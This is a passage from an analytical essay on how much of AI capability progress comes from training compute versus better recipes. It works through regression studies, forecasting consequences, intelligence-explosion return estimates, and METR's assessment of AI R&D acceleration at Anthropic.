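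The last method can also exaggerate progress by following only the successes that used the least training compute. MIRI's estimate of 16 to 60 times a year comes from a similar method. In an extreme case, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. An analyst who treated this as a month of progress would get a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, per year.

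The best models gained about 0.55 units a year in total. If 0.30 of this would have happened at constant compute, recipe changes produced about half the progress at the frontier. The 0.30 estimate has an uncertainty range of about 0.1 to 0.5, so recipes' share could be anywhere from a fifth to nine-tenths.

### What 809 models show

A much larger regression gives most of the credit at the frontier to compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Matthias Mertens and two colleagues at MIT analyse 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They leave out reasoning models because they have no data on the compute those models use to think. Their measure is MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with scores adjusted for guessing. If y is a model's score as a fraction, the equation is

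ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 log₁₀ C + period + developer + model

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, or log-odds. Multiplying compute by ten adds 0.789 to it, which would raise a score from 50% to 69%. The period term measures progress that all developers shared, the developer term measures a developer's lasting advantage, and the model term is what remains.

Dividing any of these terms by 0.789 converts it to powers of ten of compute. The period term rose by 0.692, equivalent to 7.5 times as much compute. Compared with small developers' models, Microsoft's were about 60 times as compute-efficient and DeepSeek's were 2.3 times as efficient. After allowing for developer and period, the model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was still 41 times as efficient as the one at the 10th. On MATH Level 5, this gap was 186-fold.

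Differences within companies may therefore be as large as differences between them. But the model term includes everything the equation omits, such as errors in the compute estimates, specialisation and fine-tuning, and training on questions like those in the test. Many of the 809 models are also variants of one another. For the open models, which make up most of the sample, the researchers had training data for only 211 base models, from which 770 models on the leaderboard are derived. Two variants of the same base model can have different scores despite almost identical compute.

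### Why 32% and 88% can both be right

Mertens and colleagues report that compute explains 32% of the variation across all 809 models, and 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Period and developer together explain another 21% of the variation across all models, and the remaining 47% is specific to individual models. The 32% figure measures how much compute accounts for differences between models. If every developer had used exactly 10²⁵ FLOP, compute would explain none of the variation, although each model might owe most of its ability to compute.

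The frontier figure is compute's share of the sum of the terms that make up a single top model's fitted score. It is 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best in the last.

Such a share depends on the amount of compute at which the analyst starts counting, because a logarithmic scale has no natural zero. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if the count starts at about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Starting at 10²¹ FLOP would lower them to 62% and 84%. The change from one top model to the next does not depend on the starting point, which cancels out.

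### Testing the frontier result

Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the adjusted score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. According to the paper's data, compute grew from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP, or 3.7 powers of ten. At 0.789 log-odds per power of ten, compute alone accounts for a gain of 2.9, more than the whole improvement.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, and the figure of 10^27.6 FLOP relies on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai that Mertens and colleagues describe as very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* puts the cost of pretraining GPT-4.5 at around $200 million. At $3 per chip-hour, with chips that perform 10^15 operations per second running at 40% of capacity, this would buy about 10^26 FLOP. At the same price, 10^27.6 FLOP would cost about $8 billion. The conversion is rough, but it suggests that the 10^27.6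 figure could be more than ten times too high.

The slope is uncertain too. Its standard error of 0.192 implies a 95% interval of about 0.41 to 1.17, so compute's contribution could be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.3. When Mertens and colleagues fitted only the larger models from major developers, the slope was 0.467. The table shows how either change would affect the result:

| Contribution to the rise in log-odds | As published | GPT-4.5 with a tenth of the compute | Coefficients for large models |
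|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | +2.1 | +1.7 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Model | −1.3 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Total, apart from rounding | +2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |

The middle column keeps every coefficient fixed, so all the credit that compute loses goes to the model term. Refitting with corrected compute would change the slope and the other terms as well. The slope in the last column may be too low, because random errors in compute estimates make compute look less useful than it is. With both changes, compute would contribute about 1.3, or half of the improvement.

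Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the models that relied on LifeArchitect.ai. DeepSeek-V3 then became the top model of the last period, with a score of 73.2%, and compute contributed 1.5. Their table lists a total rise of 2.5, but the scores imply a rise of 1.8, and the listed contributions add up to only 1.2. Compute's contribution is about 80% of the rise implied by the scores.

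Even that share appears to depend on which parameter count is used for DeepSeek-V3. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The paper's figure of 10^25.8 FLOP matches 6ND only if N includes all 671 billion. With N at 37 billion, compute is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only four times that of Llama 2 70B. At the published slope, compute would then contribute about 0.5 of the 1.8, less than shared progress.

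A new fit could change this result, because the sample may contain other mixture-of-experts models with the same problem. Still, the check supports the frontier result much less than it first appears to. Compute probably accounts for a large part of the step from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, but these data don't establish that it accounts for 80–90%.

### Compute spent on other models

Below the frontier, the more serious omission is the compute used for teacher models. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train BERT. A regression that includes both models would show a more than thirtyfold gain, although DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT.

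*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves known distilled models out of its main estimate. Including them lowers the rate only from 6 to about 5 times a year. This is somewhat reassuring, but developers often don't disclose distillation or how much synthetic text they use, so both versions probably contain models whose teacher compute wasn't counted.

Mertens and colleagues instead count teacher models as part of a company's "secret sauce". This may help explain Microsoft's high efficiency, since Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on synthetic text. Their best example of progress in small models also relied on a teacher. Nvidia's Minitron 4B scored slightly higher than Google's older Flan-UL2 with about a fiftieth of the recorded compute, but Nvidia made it by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training the result on the larger model's outputs.

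The recorded 10^21.4 FLOP appears to cover only this last stage. Nvidia had trained the larger model on 8 trillion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, several times Flan-UL2's recorded total.

### How much data and design improve predictions

A model's release date and developer don't show which part of its recipe helped. For *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) recorded the design and training data of 92 open base models released from 2019 to 2024, ranging from 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They trained one program to predict benchmark scores from parameter and token counts alone, and another that could also use features such as the type of normalization or the share of code in the training text. They tested both programs on models left out of the fit.

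The extra features reduced the average error on every benchmark, by between 3% and 28%. For four of the tests, the errors in percentage points were:

| Test | Always guessing the median score | Parameters and tokens only | With data and design |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
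| MMLU, with five examples | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

These reductions are not shares of progress. Liu and colleagues gave the program parameters and tokens first, then measured how much the other features improved its predictions. If larger models also tended to have better data, the predictions from size already reflected some of the benefit of that data, and the added features could account only for the rest. Reversing the order would probably make data and design look more important.

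The most useful extra features mostly described the training data. Models with more code in their training text did better at programming, but above about 20–25% code they did worse at language tasks. Design choices unrelated to size had small effects, both before and after correcting for the tendency of noisy results to look large. This agrees with Patel and Han's finding that data contributed more than model design. However, the 92 models include no mixture-of-experts models, the design that gave the largest gain in Sengupta's experiment.

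Many developers had not published their data mix, so Liu and colleagues also let each model generate text freely and classified the results. For models with known training data, the share of web-like text in a model's output had a correlation of 0.92 with the share in its training data.

The researchers then tested two of the patterns by training models with 460 million parameters on different data mixtures. The results for code largely matched the predictions. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, more web text generally hurt performance, but one measure was slightly better with 50% web text than with 30%. Researchers can use a regression to choose which ingredients to test, then run an experiment to check whether those ingredients cause the difference.

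### Two models with the same training compute

An analyst can avoid estimating the effect of scale by comparing an old and a new model trained with nearly equal compute. Epoch AI does this with GPT-3, from 2020, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025. The newer model does much better on MMLU with about the same training compute, so more compute can't explain its lead.

Epoch AI converted the lead into a rate using the relation between pretraining compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's earlier, non-reasoning models. It found that recipes had improved by a factor of about 2 to 5 a year, which compounds to between 32 and about 3,000 over five years. This rate is too low, as is Ho and Berg's estimate for reasoning models, because the larger GPT models also had better recipes.

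Other differences could make the rate too high. The newer model reasons before it answers, and training compute doesn't include the compute used for that reasoning. It may also have been trained on more multiple-choice questions or on the outputs of a larger model. GPT-3's compute was split poorly between parameters and tokens, which accounts for some of the gap. But reasoning can't explain the whole gap, because the DataComp-LM model from 2024 also beat GPT-3 with less compute and had no reasoning training.

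## What wrong attribution does to capability forecasts

The regressions on released models are consistent with very different divisions of credit between compute and recipe. A forecaster who picks the wrong division may not find out for years, because the forecast stays accurate until compute growth or recipe improvement speeds up or slows down.

### Crediting compute with the recipe's gains

Suppose the best model's score rises by 10 points while training compute and software efficiency each improve tenfold, and each contributes 5 of the points. One forecaster looks only at compute and concludes that ten times more of it is worth 10 points. Another credits everything to better recipes and concludes that a tenfold gain in efficiency is worth 10 points. Their forecasts for the next period would be:

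| What happens next | Actual gain | Forecast from compute alone | Forecast from recipes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and software both improve tenfold | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Compute grows tenfold, recipe stays the same | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Software improves tenfold, compute stays flat | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Software improves tenfold, compute triples | 7.4 | 4.8 | 10 |

Both forecasters are right if the old trends continue, so a good record so far is no evidence that either has correctly attributed progress to scale and recipe. Their disagreement matters for decisions that change only one input. A company that pays for ten times more compute and keeps its recipe would get half the improvement the first forecaster predicted. A government that froze training compute on the same advice would expect progress to stop, but half of it would continue.

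### Treating software progress as independent of compute

The table is based on the assumption that recipes improve just as fast whether or not compute grows. If they don't, a forecaster can correctly split past progress between scale and recipe changes and still make a wrong forecast.

Suppose compute has been growing 4 times a year and software efficiency 3 times, so effective compute has grown 12 times a year. Compute growth then falls to 1.5 times a year. If software progress is unaffected, effective compute grows 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 times a year. But suppose a share d of software's logarithmic gain depends on compute growth and slows in proportion to it. If compute now grows c times a year, software efficiency improves each year by a factor of

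3^(1 − d + d · ln c/ln 4)

With c at 1.5, ln c/ln 4 is about 0.29. If d is one-half, software improves 2.0 times a year and effective compute grows about 3.1 times. If d is 1, software improves only 1.4 times a year and effective compute grows 2.1 times. The number of years needed for a thousandfold gain in effective compute depends on both c and d:

| Yearly growth in compute | Software independent of compute | Half dependent | Fully dependent |
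|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.8 years | 2.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 2.5 times | 3.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.2 years |
| 1.5 times | 4.6 years | 6.2 years | 9.5 years |
| None | 6.3 years | 12.6 years | Never |

Whether software progress depends on compute growth makes no difference to the forecast while compute keeps growing fourfold a year, and only a modest difference at 2.5 times a year. If compute growth falls to 1.5 times a year, assuming full dependence doubles the waiting time. The effect also varies with the rate of software progress. If software improves 10 times a year and compute grows 1.5 times, a thousandfold gain would take 2.6 years if software progress is independent of compute growth and 6.4 years if it is fully dependent.

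Software progress can depend on compute in two ways. Some recipe changes help more in larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, so part of the measured progress stops when runs stop growing. Researchers also need compute to test ideas for new recipes.

### How fast compute is growing now

The fourfold rate is a better estimate of past growth than of current growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown 4–5-fold a year since 2010, but note that there is little data on models released after 2024. Chip supply is easier to track. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

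Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while if developers take chips from other uses. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs in 2024. It could therefore have made those runs up to ten times larger, but only once, and only by giving up all other uses of that compute, including the experiments that produce better recipes.

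Growth in compute could speed up or slow down. Higher revenue pays for more chips, and Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in the first part of 2026. But local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and Cunningham and colleagues add that training budgets may eventually grow too large for the economy to support.

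### What published forecasts assume

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms, and AI researchers in the scenario speed up only that half. The same group's later AI Futures Model multiplies training compute by a separate software efficiency, which grows with research labour and compute for experiments. GATE, Epoch AI's model of an increasingly automated economy, also combines physical compute with software efficiency, which research spending can raise.

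None of these forecasts credits compute with all progress, so they avoid the first error, but they are more exposed to the second. Anson Ho observed for Epoch AI in February 2026 that in models of automated AI research, software progress comes either from research effort alone or from research effort and compute for experiments. He knew of none that explicitly included larger training runs as a source of software progress. If compute growth slows sharply, such models may therefore predict faster progress than would occur.

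*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, makes nearly the opposite assumption. It forecasts the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task they can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. In its model, spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, so time horizons grow in proportion to the growth of compute. Under OpenAI's projection of its compute, AI systems would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies.

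This corresponds to the last column of the table. We can't tell from the historical record whether that column or the first is right, because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which is consistent with any degree of dependence between them.

### The returns parameter

The division of credit matters most in forecasts of AI that speeds up AI research. Some forecasters expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve the software they run on, become better or more numerous researchers, and then improve it faster, without more chips. Whether progress would speed up or fade depends largely on the return to software research and development, r. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2ʳ, so r is 1 if efficiency doubles and 2 if it quadruples.

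The threshold is 1, for a reason we can work out in a few steps. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and their research output is proportional to software efficiency. To double efficiency, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). But after each doubling the AI systems produce effort twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next ones take:

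| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

With r at 2, efficiency would double an unlimited number of times within about 41 months. In practice some limit would stop the doublings, but efficiency could improve a great deal first.

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, both on a logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each has tripled every year, which gives ln 3/ln 3 = 1. They base the figure for effort on growth in laboratory staff and in the stock of chips.

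Faster software progress raises the estimate of r because the same growth in effort must have produced more. Ho thinks that software efficiency improves about tenfold a year, which gives ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1. He describes the correction as several-fold, but on this formula it is about twofold. He is also unsure whether progress was that fast before the recent growth of post-training. The assumption that research effort triples each year may be out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort now grows much faster than threefold a year, r is lower than these estimates.

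The dependence of software progress on training compute also lowers r. During a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips barely grows, so progress that came from scaling up old discoveries should not count as a return to research. If software progress would have been half as fast with constant training compute, r is half as large. Ho's estimate of 2.1 then falls to about 1, and Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 1 falls to 0.5. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes the same calculation and concedes that this could very plausibly block an explosion.

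### How much better research must become

AI systems do not yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI must help researchers for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Their condition has three factors:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of ln(software efficiency) > 1

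They set the first factor at 1. They estimate the third at 6.5 from a regression across released models, so ten times more effective compute adds about 15 points. The second factor must then exceed 1/6.5, which means each additional point must raise research effort by at least about 15%.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. If the entire gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is lower. They consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and they expect the gain per point to rise as models improve.

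The result depends heavily on the division of credit. Keeping their other figures and changing only the return to research gives:

| Yearly software progress | Part that depends on growing training compute | Return to research | Needed gain in effort per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | None | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3 times | Half | 0.5 | 31% |
| 10 times | None | 2.1 | 7% |
| 10 times | Half | 1.0 | 15% |

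At Ho's rate and with no dependence on compute, the reported 9% would already exceed the threshold. If researchers were only twice as productive, each point would have added about 4%, which is below the threshold in every row.

The factor of 6.5 may itself contain the first error, since models with more compute have often had better recipes as well. If compute alone had half the effect the regression attributes to it, all four thresholds would double. Cunningham and colleagues also treat a gain in software efficiency as equivalent to the same gain in compute, and they acknowledge that this equivalence fails if recipe improvements depend on scale.

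Their condition holds compute fixed, but better AI also earns money that developers can spend on chips and data. When they add these economic loops to the model, progress can accelerate even if progress from software research alone would fade. These loops take longer because companies have to build data centres.

### Whether research can continue without more compute

If a shortage of compute stopped researchers from finding better recipes, software progress would slow even where the recipes worked well in small models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines this by listing 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. It estimates the total compute and the hardware capacity used to develop each one.

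Among innovations that took significant resources, the requirements doubled each year. Training compute grew faster, so these experiments should have become easier to run. Barnett also found that developers could still have produced half of the 36 innovations if their total compute had been capped at the amount used to train GPT-2, or if their hardware had been capped at eight Nvidia H100 chips. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

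This is good evidence that researchers can discover many techniques with little compute, but half of the innovations may not account for half of the gain. In Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, just two changes produced most of the improvement since 2012, so the effect of a cap depends on which innovations it would have prevented. A technique that took little compute to develop may also need a large training run to be useful. Ho's example is reasoning training, which probably would not have helped a model as small as GPT-2. Barnett's result therefore concerns the compute needed to find recipes, and the benefit of using them could still depend strongly on compute.

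Automated researchers may also need more experiments than human researchers do. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small GPT-2-style model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, much sooner than returns to spending on human labour do. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking the low apples. An earlier study by Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well extra research labour can replace experimental compute, but its results were inconclusive.

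AI might also speed up only some parts of research. Suppose training has two necessary stages that each take half the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Total compute falls to 55%, a 1.8-fold efficiency gain. Even if that stage needed no compute at all, the gain would be only twofold. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making code faster, and less with new architectures. Extrapolating the spurt would greatly overestimate future progress.

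Ho thinks compute bottlenecks are probably strong but not strong enough to rule out an explosion. He reasons that if researchers could easily find large improvements at fixed compute, they would have found them already. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers with growing budgets had little reason to look. Ho also concedes that the bottleneck may be weaker for data, since AI systems might raise capabilities just by building better practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

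### Whether data would stop the acceleration

If better data produced much of the past gain, as Patel and Han's experiments suggest, a forecast that extrapolates software progress assumes that data will keep improving at the same rate. So far, developers have mostly improved data by extracting what people already know. They filter human writing, pay specialists to demonstrate their work, and turn existing software into practice tasks. These methods can't raise data quality far above that of the best human work.

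Forethought accepts this and admits that forecasts of an explosion, including its own, may have been too aggressive. Above the human level, AI systems would have to create better examples from scratch, by thinking for longer or by setting themselves problems whose answers they can check. Reinforcement learning already produces solutions that no human wrote, so this is possible, but it is harder.

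A second difficulty is that current models need far more examples than people do. They learned how the Transformer works from many posts, tutorials and pieces of code, not from the original paper. When AI systems invent a replacement, no such collection will exist, and they may be worse at research on the new design than on the old one. They could write the missing material themselves, but this would take extra effort, which Forethought calls a paradigm tax.

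Forethought argues that both problems would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same proportion. If doublings that would have taken 12, 8.5 and 6 months each take 50% longer, they take 18, 12.7 and 9 months, so each is still faster than the last. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

The argument depends on the handicap staying the same. If it grew by half at each step, the same three doublings would take 18, 19 and 20 months, so progress would slow. Forethought offers some evidence that the handicap is small, since data quality in many fields is already close to the best human level, plausibly without having slowed software progress. But no one has yet observed what happens several steps beyond that level.

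Forethought is less worried about a shortage of raw text, because software progress reduces the amount of data needed and researchers can reuse the same text in every experiment. But it is confident only about the period after AI has matched human researchers. It thinks data could significantly delay AI reaching that point, because little existing data shows good research judgement and reinforcement learning seems to transfer only partly to new kinds of task. Forethought also treats the dependence of recipes on training scale as a compute problem, so its conclusion about data doesn't settle whether an explosion would occur.

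### What METR measured at Anthropic

In November 2026, the evaluation group METR published an unusually direct look at whether this feedback has begun, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

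The main measurement is the growth of Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. METR's estimates were:

| Comparison with the earlier rate | Factor |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors influenced the first speed-up in late 2025. It is also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

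This only partly separates compute from recipe. METR rules out one explanation for the *change* in pace, but its public report doesn't divide the total progress between the two. Anthropic's redactions include METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks. METR states that Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

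Without a division of earlier progress between compute and recipe, the same index scores are consistent with very different accelerations in research. If compute has kept growing at the same rate and total progress is now twice as fast, the implied speedup in recipe progress depends on how much compute contributed before. If compute contributed half of the earlier progress, with the recipe contributing the rest, recipe progress must now be three times as fast. It must be six times as fast if compute contributed 80%, and 2.25 times as fast if compute contributed 20%.

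The cause is uncertain as well. Software progress requires both research labour and compute for experiments, and METR's conclusion about training compute doesn't settle how much the second of these contributed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

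Tadepalli argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. When productivity and compute both double, software progress doubles, but the productivity increase accounts for only 55% of the logarithmic gain. Tadepalli estimates that counting the extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

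The formula gives some support to this view. With R&D compute unchanged, tripling software progress would require labour to become about seven times as productive, well above the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. So either extra compute contributed, or recipes accounted for more than half of the earlier progress, or total progress less than doubled. But the exponents are assumptions, and other values would change the result.

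Others question whether the trend reflects AI-assisted research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the pace of improvement in OpenAI's models also doubled in 2024, when reasoning training arrived and coding agents were still too weak to explain it. Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025. Each company therefore had one doubling, and Anthropic's may have come from the same change in method, adopted later.

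An analysis by Epoch AI found that reasoning models improve about two to three times as fast as other models. This difference is hard to interpret because more compute per answer and heavier use of reinforcement learning arrived within the same few months.

Part of the rise could also be a single jump from scale, because Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than its Opus models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph by model family and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the data quite well, while a jump alone does not. If so, growth still accelerated, but by less than METR's main estimate.

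### Past forecasts and what happened

Few forecasts have separated compute from recipe clearly enough to be scored on it. Ajeya Cotra's model based on biological comparisons is a useful case because its inputs were explicit. It originally put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050. According to Epoch AI, the writer Scott Alexander argued that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra had underestimated software progress. Cotra's more recent estimates are probably in the 2030s. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so only the estimate of software progress has been wrong so far. It was too low, as we would expect from our first example when someone gives recipes too little credit.

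Forecasts of AI's effect on research have also tended to be too low. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The top of that range just reaches the lowest figure METR considers unsurprising. Mowshowitz also judges that METR's result puts Anthropic several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

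In a July note on researchers' productivity, METR (2026) guessed that AI might double the overall pace of research and development within about a year, once it made researchers about 3.5 times as productive. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 gives almost exactly this result, since 3.5^0.55 is about 2.0. The note excludes gains from more compute, so its forecast isn't directly comparable with METR's later measurement of total progress.

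An earlier exercise tried to avoid such mismatches. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked experts and skilled forecasters how likely the growth of effective compute was to accelerate threefold by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among forecasters, though METR saw signs that some participants had interpreted the definition differently. If Anthropic's index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, a doubling of the index's pace would be a twofold acceleration at one company, still short of the threshold with more than two years left until the deadline.

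Recent data provide an early, imperfect test of the idea that software progress depends entirely on compute. Growth in the computing power of chips sold slowed sharply after 2023. If growth in the compute available for training and research slowed similarly, full dependence implies that capability growth should have slowed too. Instead, Epoch AI's index of the best models rose faster after April 2024 than before, and Anthropic's rose faster still after October 2025. But chip sales are a poor measure of how much compute any one laboratory uses, and developers were also shifting compute into reinforcement learning and longer answers. The evidence counts against full dependence, but it isn't enough to tell half dependence from none.
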